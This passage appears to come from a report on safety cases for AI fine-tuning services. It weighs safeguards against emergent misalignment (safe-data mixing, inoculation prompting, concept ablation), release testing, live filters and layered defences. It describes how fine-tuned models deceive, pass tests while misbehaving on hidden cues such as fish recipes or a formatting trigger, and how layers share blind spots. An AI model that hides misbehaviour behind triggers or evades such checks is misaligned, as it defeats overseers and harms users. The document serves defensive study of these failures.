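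**Mixing in safe data.** The provider spreads harmless requests with helpful answers evenly through the customer's file. The researchers took these examples from WildGuardMix, a public dataset, and added about 270 to a file of 5,400, or 5%.

In a revised version of the paper, Kaczér and colleagues chose the safe examples more carefully, using perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text a low probability. They scored each candidate with an aligned model and with deliberately misaligned ones, then chose examples by the gap between the scores, aiming to find those that best separate good behaviour from bad. They also filtered out refusals. They estimate that the scoring adds 1% or less to the cost of training for a service that runs 100 jobs of 6,000 examples.

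The table averages their results for the 7-billion-parameter model over the four files.

| Method | Misaligned answers, general questions | Harmful answers, file's own subject | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| Output penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Projection | 10.8% | 20.5% | 3.3% |
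| 5% safe data | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% safe data, chosen by perplexity gap | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The feature penalty did not help at any strength the researchers tried. Projection removed less than half of the misalignment and erased much of what the model had learned. The remaining safeguards are the output penalty and the safe data.

### What the output penalty costs

The output penalty nearly eliminated misalignment, but the model learned the customer's file only about half as well. The penalty applies to every departure from the original model, including the ones the customer wants.

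Kaczér and colleagues invented an arithmetic task to measure this on harmless data. The symbols change meaning, so that + might mean multiply and × might mean add. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model answered between 30% and 38% of problems correctly on the three versions with swapped symbols. With the penalty, it answered 0%, 1% and 0% correctly, the same as before any training. The original model gives the right answers almost no probability, so the model has to change a lot to learn them.

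Few customers want to redefine addition, and on a more realistic task, answering questions in Faroese, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, which was 44.6% compared with 41.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers leave open how much the penalty would hinder real customers.

A weaker penalty helps with only some files. At λ = 0.03, misalignment from the insecure-code file fell from 4.0% to 0.5%, and the model kept nearly all of its skill. With the legal file, the same setting cut misalignment only from 25.3% to 18.4%. Raising λ to 0.1 cut it to about 3%, but harmful legal answers also fell, from 22.7% to 9.2%. A provider can apply the penalty without looking at the data, but the best strength depends on what the data contain, as was true of the best adapter rank.

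The protection may also be easy to undo. Kaczér and colleagues report that Turner, Soligo and others used the same kind of penalty in 2025 to produce a model that misbehaved only on the narrow subject it was trained on, and that a little more training without the penalty made it broadly misaligned. A provider that lets customers fine-tune an already fine-tuned model would therefore have to apply the penalty to every job.

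### What safe data achieves

Safe data is the more practical of the two. The provider can add the same examples to every file, and 5% more data means about 5% more training. The model can still learn the customer's task. In the swapped-symbols task, it learned about as well with the safe data as without it.

Larger models may need more safe examples. The researchers repeated the main experiment on Qwen2.5-32B, where about 30% of answers were misaligned without a safeguard. Adding 5% of chosen safe examples reduced this to 4.5%, compared with 1.0% on the smaller model. They had to add 50% to reduce it to 0.3%, which raises the cost of every job by about half. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, most of the figures come from single training runs, and both models are much smaller than the leading closed ones. C would have to find the right amount for its own model.

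The source of the safe examples also affects coherence. In early experiments, adding more safe data made the smaller model's answers less coherent. When the 32-billion-parameter model wrote the safe answers itself, about 2% of its answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with about 7% when it was trained on safe answers from the public dataset. A provider can easily do this because it has the base model.

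It is surprising that 5% safe examples is ever enough, since Wang and colleagues' health data misaligned GPT-4o even when three-quarters of the answers in it were correct. Kaczér and colleagues' safe examples were general conversation rather than correct answers on the customer's subject, and the test questions were also general conversation. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour is worse on prompts that resemble the bad training data. The safe examples might teach the model to behave well in ordinary chat but change it less elsewhere.

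The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on a mix of harmful and harmless data fit this too, since they misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the harmful examples. But they misbehaved less than models trained without the harmless data, so mixing did more than hide the problem. C could claim that its safe data reduces misalignment, but it would need to test with such cues before claiming that the misalignment is gone.

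None of these experiments tested the methods against a bad grader. Kaczér and colleagues did run reinforcement learning on school maths problems with a 3-billion-parameter model, and adding safe data barely affected its accuracy. This shows that the safeguard doesn't get in the way of learning, but not that it would have stopped the insurer's model from inventing policy numbers.

### Inoculation prompting

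A provider can also leave the answers in the file alone and change the instructions before them. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, began each training example with a sentence asking for the unwanted behaviour, trained the model as usual, and then used it without the sentence.

In their simplest example, a model trained on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters picks up both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, GPT-4.1 learned to use capitals, though less reliably, and went on answering in English. Their explanation is that training changes a model only as much as it must to fit the data. If the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, the model can fit the examples without learning to answer in Spanish in general.

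An experiment on a small Qwen model supports this. The model first learned that a character called Alice speaks German and one called Bob speaks Spanish. It was then trained on German answers with the instruction "You are Alice", and Bob went on speaking Spanish. Without the first stage, Bob switched to German despite the same instruction, so the instruction works only if the model already connects it with the behaviour.

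Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music, and the models still learned the narrow tasks. Schreiber and Goldstein report that misaligned answers from GPT-4.1 mini fell from about 20% to about 3%. The control in Betley and colleagues' study, in which the insecure code was requested for teaching, probably worked the same way.

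A provider could add this sentence to every file without reading any of them, and it seems to do little harm to honest customers' results. Kaczér and colleagues found that it slightly improved the Faroese results and made no real difference to school maths. However, the effect of the wording is hard to predict. "You are malicious" reduced misalignment to almost nothing, while "You are evil" reduced it much less. A general sentence also can't cover every trait. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on number lists from a model with a preference for owls. Instructions that mentioned owls, even "You hate owls", stopped GPT-4.1 from acquiring the preference, but instructions about loving birds did not, so a provider would have to know that the trait involved owls.

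Inoculation prompting has the best record on capable models. Tan and colleagues ran most of their experiments on GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, though OpenAI has since released several stronger models. Dubiński and colleagues point out that the method has also been used to train frontier models, in an Anthropic study where telling a model that cheating was acceptable stopped the cheating from spreading. Anthropic had chosen the tasks, so it knew which behaviour to inoculate against, but a provider training on a stranger's file usually doesn't know which behaviour to target.

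### Behaviour that prompts bring back

Inoculated models behave well with no instructions, or with the usual ones about being helpful, honest and harmless. But Tan and colleagues found that "You are evil" easily brought the misalignment back in a model trained on insecure code. That instruction is unusual, and a provider could block it. "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also brought back some of the misalignment. A software company might well put "You write secure code" at the top of every conversation, and would then see misaligned behavior that the provider's tests had missed.

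Later work has made the problem easier to predict but has not solved it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt brings back more of the behaviour when the model's internal activity on it is closer to its activity on the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did. A provider could use the measure to choose which prompts to test, but it would still have to come up with the candidate prompts.

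*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the ordinary words with an invented one, which no customer would type by accident. Every prompt containing the invented word raised misalignment, and prompts that negated it or used an English synonym often did too. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tests another variant, stratified inoculation, under six kinds of prompt that do not ask for the unwanted behaviour. Stratified inoculation leaked less than the ordinary method in all 36 comparisons, by a clear margin in 33, but some leakage remained.

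Inoculation prompting therefore reduces misalignment in ordinary use, but some of what remains is hidden until a trigger appears. This helps support a claim about total harm, since most conversations won't contain a trigger. It only weakly supports a claim that the model never sabotages anyone's work, because an unlucky customer could trigger the behaviour in every conversation.

### Blocking the harmful concept

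If the persona explanation is right, a provider could prevent the training from drawing on the malicious character. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this in 2025 as concept-ablation fine-tuning. The provider finds a direction v in the model's internal activity that stands for the unwanted concept, and removes it from the activity h during training:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where v has length 1. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), then h · v = 3 and h′ = (0, 4). The model has to fit the customer's file using what is left, so the training has less reason to strengthen the concept.

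Schreiber and Goldstein report that this method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold on two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Mistral-Small-24B, and balanced task performance and alignment better than early stopping did in their tests. The drawback is that each model needs its own sparse autoencoder, and a person has to work out what its components mean. A large developer could do this work, since OpenAI's researchers did it for GPT-4o, but nobody seems to have published a test of the method on a model of that size.

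The provider wouldn't need to read the customer's data if the same few directions mattered for every file. Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" suggests that the same directions might matter, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that blocking the direction for bad advice could leave the one for insecure code open.

Fine-tuning may also get around the safeguard. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a similar method that penalises the model only when fine-tuning pushes selected components beyond their original level in the harmful direction. Unlike the output penalty, it doesn't restrict other changes, which should help customers with unusual tasks. But misalignment could return when training went on for long enough, so a provider using such a method would still want to limit the number of training steps.

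### What the safeguards leave to a malicious customer

Like limits on training settings, these methods do little when the customer's task is itself harmful. With 5% safe data added, Qwen2.5-7B answered 52% of the medical questions harmfully, the same share as with no safeguard.

Inoculation does not protect refusals either. On a standard test of harmful requests, Tan and colleagues found that inoculated models gave slightly more harmful answers than models fine-tuned in the ordinary way, though the difference was too small to be significant. They suggest doing the inoculated training before safety training. A provider that sells fine-tuning starts from a model that has already had its safety training, so it would have to repeat some of that training after every job. That might restore refusals, but Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless training after harmful training too left misalignment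 that the right cue could bring out.

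## Testing the fine-tuned model before release

Screening, limits and training safeguards all act before or during training, so each involves predicting what the training will do. A provider can also examine the fine-tuned model after training. Developer C's safety argument then uses the premise that the provider catches a harmful model before anyone uses it.

Testing measures the outcome directly, so C needs no theory of how fine-tuning generalises. By testing after each job, C can check the closeness claim for one fine-tuned model at a time. A malicious file, an oddly written chemistry archive and a grader that rewards invented policy numbers can all make a model worse, and a good enough test would catch the harm from all three, as well as from causes nobody has discovered yet. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in much this way, by asking a fine-tuned model ordinary questions.

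In return, C has to know which prompts to test. Users will send a fine-tuned model far more prompts than any tester can try, and the model may behave well on all the tested prompts but badly on others.

### What OpenAI and Microsoft test

OpenAI starts checking a fine-tuned model as soon as training ends. The check covers 13 categories, including hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, propaganda, sensitive data, and advice that breaks OpenAI's policies. When a model fails, OpenAI tells the customer which categories caused the failure and suggests using this information to decide what to retrain. Its guide doesn't give the test prompts, their number, or how many bad answers a category can have before the model fails.

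Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, describes a test that simulates conversations with the finished model, as Microsoft does for base models. The test checks for violence, sexual content, hate or unfairness, and self-harm. If the model produces too much of any of these, the customer can't deploy it and doesn't pay for the training. Customers can't change the thresholds, and Microsoft doesn't give their values.

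A model can probably pass even if it gives some harmful answers. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note*, which covers its general evaluation tools, defines a "defect rate" as the share of test cases that exceed a set level of severity. If the fine-tuning check works the same way, Microsoft sets one threshold for how bad an answer must be to count and another for how many such answers it accepts. Microsoft logs only whether the model is deployable, so the record doesn't show whether a model passed easily or only just.

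The premise also requires the test to run. In *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, a customer on OpenAI's forum posted the log of a job in which OpenAI's system created the model, tried to test it, and gave up after three retries because of internal errors. The customer asked whether the model was usable, since it already existed when the test began. The post doesn't answer this, but C would have to specify in its safety case whether a test that doesn't finish blocks deployment. Blocking deployment would delay customers, but otherwise C would be releasing an untested model.

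The test can also change. Another customer reported in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* that a model had passed OpenAI's checks, but a new model trained on the same data with the same settings failed them. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Whatever the cause, a pass is evidence about one model on one version of the test, so C should record the version and retest older models when it improves the test.

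A customer can also keep submitting models until one passes. Suppose a harmful model has a 90% chance of failing the test, and the customer trains ten slightly different versions whose results are independent. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Messages about which categories a model failed make this easier, though honest customers need them. The provider can limit repeated attempts by counting failures per customer and having staff review anyone who fails repeatedly.

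### Refusal loss or emergent misalignment

Neither company states in its guide whether its test checks for refusal loss or emergent misalignment. The name "refusals_v3" suggests that OpenAI sends the model harmful requests and counts how often it complies, which would measure refusal loss. Customers who posted in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* quoted errors from the same test in the hate, illicit and sexual categories, which would fit a set of forbidden requests for each category. But the name in an error message is weak evidence of what the test contains.

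Microsoft's simulated conversations might catch some emergent misalignment if the simulated users make innocent remarks and not only provocative ones. For example, if a simulated user says she is bored and the model suggests electrocution, the answer falls under self-harm even though she asked for nothing harmful.

Neither list of categories includes deception, sabotage, flawed code or invented facts. The insurer's model that makes up policy numbers could pass both tests, and so could a model that quietly gives an accountant wrong figures. Testing refusals does little to catch such models. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent missed most harmful models when it had only a standard set of harmful requests to test them with.

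### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives a harmful answer to a share p of prompts, and the provider tests it on n prompts chosen independently. The chance that every answer is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that could plausibly produce a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After n clean answers, the provider can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. This approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

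| Clean answers | Harmful rate could still be up to | Harmful answers per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

A model with a true rate of harmful answers of 0.1% would give about 1,000 of them in a million requests, but it would get through a 300-prompt test with no failures 74% of the time. A provider that tolerates some failures learns even less, since three harmful answers out of 300 are compatible with a rate of up to 2.6%.

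A rate of 0.1% might be acceptable if C's claim is about total harm, but not if C claims that nobody can get weapon instructions. To support the stronger claim by testing alone, C would need hundreds of thousands of answers from every fine-tuned model.

The prompts also have to be independent. If a tester asks eight questions 100 times each, the 800 answers say a lot about those eight questions and much less about any others. A model that behaves well on eight randomly chosen questions could still misbehave on up to 31% of questions of the same kind. (With n this small, 3/n is a poor approximation, and the exact formula gives 31%.)

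*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) tested 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, made from two base models and two datasets, and found that safety scores did not reliably repeat even when only the random seed or the number of epochs changed. A provider therefore can't test one model and assume that another trained on the same file would get the same score.

Most importantly, the bound covers only prompts like those in the test. If a provider draws 3,000 prompts from a list of forbidden requests and the model refuses them all, the provider has learned only about forbidden requests. More prompts from the same list won't show how the model handles other tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet.

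### Eight behaviours instead of one score

A test can cover more by measuring several kinds of misbehaviour separately. EMERGE, a benchmark by Domingues and colleagues, has 3,202 test items, about 400 for each of eight behaviours: abusive content, anti-human sentiment, dangerous content, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The researchers sample ten answers to each open-ended prompt, and two AI judges from different companies score every answer from 0 to 100 against written instructions for that behaviour.

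The benchmark leaves out items on the same subject as the training file. For example, a model trained on insecure code isn't tested on requests for malware, because failing them might show only that it had learned its narrow task. The pointed questions alone did not cause the bad answers, since the control models, trained on acceptable answers, barely changed.

They measure each behaviour as a change from the base model. If r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterwards, the shift is

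(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

the share of the possible worsening that actually occurred. A model that goes from 60% to 77% on some behaviour has used 17 of the 40 points available, which gives a shift of 0.425.

Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on each of 13 harmful files. The table gives each model's average shift across all eight behaviours and its shifts on three of them.

| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Dangerous content | CBRN |
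|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 0.176 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.275 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.172 | 0.036 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.105 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.088 | 0.053 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

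A provider's tests could miss the change in Gemma-4-31B. The model became much more deceptive but hardly changed on dangerous content, which is close to what commercial tests look for. Deception was the largest shift for nine of the 13 files, but neither OpenAI nor Microsoft lists it as a test category. The refusal rate wouldn't have revealed the problem either, since its average change over the files was no more than 6.3 percentage points for any model.

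A single overall score doesn't show this kind of difference. The researchers also ran Betley and colleagues' eight main questions on all 104 fine-tuned models, one for each pairing of model and file. The score on those questions was a fair guide to how much a model had changed overall (its rank correlation with the average shift was 0.84) but a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with the same score, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on average on the eight questions but had a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on a harmful maths file also produced a score of zero, with a shift of 0.31 in deception.

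The base models already deceived on 46% to 70% of the deception items, so a provider can't apply the 3/n bound to these items and has to compare the fine-tuned model with the base model instead. With 400 independent answers from each model and rates near 60%, a difference of less than about seven points could be due to chance.

Some of the shifts may also reflect lost ability. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and a model that has become worse at answering may make mistakes that look like dishonesty. The researchers ran the training only once for each combination of model and file, and they chose the most blatant version of each harmful file. An honest customer's file would probably cause smaller shifts, which are harder to detect.

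C could set a separate threshold for each behaviour, which would require up to about 32,000 answers for each fine-tuned model. That would give its alignment argument some evidence on deception, which the published commercial checks appear not to provide. It would still not test prompts that resemble the customer's data, which EMERGE excludes by design.

### Models that pass and misbehave later

Dubiński and colleagues deliberately made models that pass the standard questions but misbehave when a prompt contains a cue from the training data. They call this conditional misalignment. In one experiment, they had GPT-4.1 write recipes with a poisonous ingredient in every fish dish and none in the others. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture in which 20% of the recipes were poisonous.

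The model gave no misaligned answers when asked variants of Betley and colleagues' eight questions 100 times each. It also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a standard test of truthfulness. By the 3/n rule, 800 answers with none misaligned would put the misalignment rate below 0.4%. But when the researchers changed one question so that the bored user was on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck "in the maritime industry", 4.3% were misaligned.

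Dubiński and colleagues think a model can fit a harmful training file either by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse when it sees features of the harmful examples. If most of the file is harmless, general misbehaviour fits it badly because the model would get the ordinary recipes wrong, while misbehaving only when fish comes up fits the whole file. But once that cue appears, the model also gives bad advice on subjects unrelated to cooking.

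The same happened when they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat. With no cue, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the training file was insecure code. When a system prompt told the models to write each answer as a Python string, a training file with only 20% insecure code produced rates of 22.3% and 31.2%.

A provider whose model fails its test might try to repair it by fine-tuning it on a small amount of harmless data, which Wang and colleagues found can make a misaligned model behave well again. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o models trained on insecure code, using up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterwards, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python instruction, 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times as many as without it. The repair removed most of the misalignment,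 but a test without that instruction would overstate how much.

Triggers can be hard to guess. In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples, and used inoculation prompting to stop it adopting his identity. Without a system prompt, most of the models rarely or never called themselves Hitler. With the inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", they nearly always did. They also did so in many answers when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

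Dubiński and colleagues conclude that someone who doesn't know the harmful training data is unlikely to guess the cues. A provider is better placed because it has the customer's file and can put the standard questions inside the system prompts and answer formats found there. This takes little effort, and the customer will probably use the model in that setting. If a firm's training conversations all begin with its own instructions, its real conversations will too, so testing the model without them covers a situation its users rarely meet.

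Wang and colleagues also suggest auditing a model's internal activity as an early warning. A provider could check whether components like the "toxic persona" have become more active, without waiting for a harmful answer. But if such a component becomes active only when a cue appears, the provider would still have to find the cue.

OpenAI gave Dubiński and colleagues access to fine-tuning without its safety filters. The resulting models passed the researchers' tests, but nobody knows whether they would have passed OpenAI's. The fish recipes are also artificial, because an honest customer is unlikely to have a file in which every harmful example shares one obvious feature. A company might come close if all the bad advice in its data came from one department's old emails.

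### Filters on a model in use

Once customers are using a fine-tuned model, the provider can run classifiers on each request and answer. According to Microsoft's *default safety policies*, the company's filters check for hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm, copyrighted material and attempts to override the model's instructions. OpenAI suggests that customers use the scores from its public moderation tool to block content, send it for human review, or act against an account.

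Such filters are valuable to a misuse argument because the customer's training can't weaken them. Instructions for making a nerve agent are recognisable whichever model wrote them, and the request usually reveals the user's intent too. Suppose a customer has trained away a model's refusals, and a filter blocks 95% of the dangerous answers. An attacker who gets the model to produce 100 such answers will almost certainly see at least one. If the provider closes the account after the third blocked answer, the attacker's chance of seeing one falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

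That calculation assumes the provider can identify the attacker. If a business has put the fine-tuned model on a public website, all requests arrive through the business's account. The provider would have to close the website or ask the business to find the user.

It also assumes that the filter is switched on. Microsoft's customers can configure its default filters, and some can get approval to loosen them. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, complained that Microsoft rejected her organisation's training data for violence even though it had this approval. The organisation had a legitimate reason, as it said it needed those examples to train a classifier. OpenAI's moderation tool works only if the customer uses it, and a customer who wanted a harmful model wouldn't. C can count live filters as a backup to its tests only for customers who can't turn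 them off, unless it keeps a list of those who have.

Filters do much less for an alignment argument, because a classifier needs access to the facts to recognise deception. If a fine-tuned model wrongly reports to the accountant that an invoice adds up, the answer is polite and contains nothing a violence or hate filter would flag. Domingues and colleagues use judges to score eight behaviours. For dangerous content, abuse, CBRN and anti-human sentiment, the judges look at whether the answer avoids the harm. For deception, hallucination, sycophancy and discrimination, they compare the answer with a reference answer or a known fact, which a live filter usually lacks.

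A provider could give a second model the customer's records and have it check a sample of answers. Checking every answer would be slow and expensive, but even a sample covers the prompts people really send, with whatever cues they contain, which no test before release can do. If the provider checks 3,000 randomly chosen answers from a model's first week and finds none that are harmful, the rate on that week's traffic is probably below 0.1%, provided the checker can recognise the harm. Some customers pay for privacy that would rule this out, and sampling finds a bad answer only after someone has read it.

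## How much the restrictions can support together

Every restriction, including testing, lets some harmful models through, so a developer will naturally use several at once. Microsoft screens the training data, trains only an adapter, tests the finished model and filters its answers after deployment. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggests a similar approach for AI in general, with independent, overlapping layers of defence so that the others still work if one fails. It compares these layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which stops every infection.

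Developer C wants to argue that its weak layers, taken together, also support a strong premise, that no harmful fine-tuned model reaches users. That depends on whether the layers miss the same fine-tuning jobs or different ones.

### Three layers that each miss 10%

Suppose C has three layers and each misses 10% of harmful fine-tuning jobs. If their failures are independent, the chance that a harmful job gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives this multiplication rule and contains the complaint that everyone recommends layers but nobody states how much protection a layer adds.

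Now suppose that 5% of harmful jobs look clean to every layer. Each layer can still miss 10% overall, if it misses all of those jobs and 5.26% of the rest. Together, the three layers miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501,

or about 5%, which is fifty times as much. A reviewer who measured each layer separately would get 10% three times in both cases and couldn't tell them apart.

If a share c of harmful jobs looks clean to every layer, and each of k layers misses a share m of all harmful jobs, then the share that gets past every layer is c + (1 − c)qᵏ, where q = (m − c)/(1 − c).

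| Layers | Harmful jobs that get past all, independent failures | Harmful jobs that get past all, 5% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% |

With a 5% blind spot, a fourth layer would add almost no protection. Improving the existing layers on jobs outside the blind spot would barely help either, because three layers that each miss 6% instead of 10% still miss about 5% together. Shrinking the blind spot from 5% to 1% would cut the combined miss rate to about 1.1%, even if each layer still missed 10%.

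Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail at once is one in ten billion if their failures are independent, but 10% if they always fail together. They compared seven alignment techniques against seven failure modes and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes. Their analysis is conceptual and doesn't cover fine-tuning services.

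Researchers in other fields have also measured failures that coincide. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which programs written independently to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem, and so do language models. Nogueira and colleagues found that a majority vote among programs written by five models gave less than half the gain in reliability that independent failures would have given.

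*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the closest measurement to C's situation. Yang tested checks on actions that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a database. Two language-model judges that each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions missed 5.2% together, but would have missed only 1.1% if their errors were independent. One of these judges paired with a list of fixed rules missed 1.3%, close to what independence predicts. Adding more rules to the list cut its own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but three judges together had already caught all the additional actions it caught. No attacker was adapting to the checks in these tests, so both pairs may miss more against one who does.

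The 10% in these examples favors C, because Egler and colleagues' auditing agent missed 44% of harmful jobs at its best setting with 1% false alarms. Three independent layers like that would together miss about 8.5%. False alarms also accumulate, because any layer can reject an honest customer. Three layers that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless jobs together flag up to 3%.

### One file against every layer

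Innocuous-looking data is the most likely cause of several layers failing together, because most of them can act only on harm they detect. A file with no harmful examples can produce a model that shows no harmful behavior until it gets a particular kind of prompt.

The file of facts that fit Hitler's biography is a good example. Every biographical answer in it, such as the name of a favourite composer, came with the same unusual formatting instruction. Dubiński and colleagues report that when researchers trained GPT-4.1 on the file without any safeguard, the model normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. But when a prompt asked for the unusual format, it acted like Hitler and became broadly misaligned.

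Suppose a customer sent this file to C. A content screen would not flag a liking for Wagner. A release test that asked the standard questions in the standard way would get good answers. C could mix in safe data, but the file already had 3,000 harmless examples, and they did not prevent the problem. A cap on epochs might help, since the researchers trained for seven, but nobody has reported how low the cap would need to be. Approval would help only if the customer had built the file on purpose, and a customer who had collected it from elsewhere might know as little about it as C did.

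A provider can also create a blind spot by looking for the same things at every stage. Microsoft's data check and its test of the finished model both screen for hate, self-harm and violence. A file of subtly wrong accounting advice fits none of these categories, so it could pass both.

Some layers even make others fail. Inoculation prompting removes the misbehaviour that standard questions reveal, but leaves some that other prompts bring out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while telling it that it was a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", which had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. Inoculation still reduced misalignment overall, so C may want to use it. But C would have to measure how well its release test works on inoculated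 models, because the test will miss more misaligned models among them than among untreated ones.

### Pairs that fail for different reasons

A filter on live answers complements almost any restriction on training, provided customers can't switch it off, because unusual training data doesn't stop it from detecting harmful answers. It still misses harmful answers that look innocent, as when a model tells an accountant that a wrong invoice adds up, so the combination supports a misuse argument much better than an alignment argument.

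A sample of live answers also complements a release test, because it contains prompts that the test may lack. But both need a judge that can recognise the harm, so a judge without the accountant's records would miss the false invoice in both.

Combining a text-based screen with one that measures internal activity also looks sensible, but no one seems to have measured how often both miss the same file.

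Customer approval and data screening probably don't make a good pair. Against accidents, approval adds almost nothing. Against attackers, both depend on the attacker being careless, and someone patient enough to register a real company will probably also disguise the file. If a tenth of attackers are skilled enough to beat every layer and the others beat none, each layer misses 10% and all of them together still miss 10%. The *International AI Safety Report* makes the related point that layered defence is unlikely to be enough alone because it focuses on preventing accidents.

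C could find out how much its layers overlap by attacking them together. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the red team faces refusals and classifiers at the same time, so the results reflect any overlap between their failures. Only a few safeguards, such as account bans, are evaluated separately. For bans, a separate team tries to get around the identity checks, and the developer converts the result into the extra time an attacker would need.

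For fine-tuning, C could run known harmful jobs through the whole service and record whether each layer rejects them, even after another layer already has. If none of 300 varied jobs got past every layer, C could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of jobs like those would. The training would cost about $36,000, based on the average of $120 per job in Egler and colleagues' study. The result would not cover kinds of file that nobody had thought of, where the layers are most likely to share a blind spot.

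### The restrictions compared

The table lists what a developer assumes when relying on each restriction. It also includes live filters, which don't restrict fine-tuning but can back up the restrictions.

| Restriction | What must be true | Whom it stops | Does it depend on how fine-tuning generalises? | What would show it failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withholding fine-tuning | No outsider can train this model through any seller and use the result | Every outsider except someone who steals the weights | No | An outsider's training job in any seller's logs, or stolen weights |
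| Approved customers only | Approved customers mean no harm, and customers who mean no harm make acceptable models | Careless attackers | Yes, for what honest customers' data will do | An approved customer's model that misbehaves, or data that doesn't match the stated purpose |
| Data screening | Files that cause harm look harmful to the screen | Anyone whose data is openly harmful, whatever they intend | Yes | A file that passes and makes a model misaligned |
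| Limits on epochs, rank and learning rate | A small change to the weights makes a small change in behaviour | Customers whose data does harm only after longer or stronger training | Yes | A harmful model trained within the limits |
| Training safeguards | The training procedure preserves general behaviour whatever the file contains | Mainly honest customers with flawed data | Yes | Misbehaviour that returns when a prompt contains a cue |
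| Testing before release | Behaviour on test prompts predicts behaviour on users' prompts | Anyone whose model misbehaves on the test prompts | Partly | A model that passes and then misbehaves in use |
| Live filters | Harm is visible in the request or the answer, and the filter is on | People seeking recognisably dangerous content | No | Dangerous answers that get through, or customers who have switched the filter off |

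Researchers have already found most of the failures in the last column for screening, training limits and training safeguards, though usually on open models or with files they designed for the purpose. Four of the seven rows depend directly on how fine-tuning generalises, so a new discovery about that could weaken all four at once.

### What developers A, B and C may claim

Developer A, which offers no fine-tuning, can claim that its test results apply to the model customers use, both for weapon instructions and for deception and sabotage. It cannot claim more than its tests found. It also still needs a ban on fine-tuning in every seller's contract and a separate case that its weights are secure.

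Developer B needs two safety cases. For its newest model, which nobody outside the company can fine-tune, it may make the same claims as A. For the older model, it may claim that the public can't get working weapon instructions from it, because the model knows too little chemistry. The removal test showed that this claim barely depends on B's vetting. But B must show that the model never had the knowledge, since fine-tuning might restore knowledge that B only suppressed.

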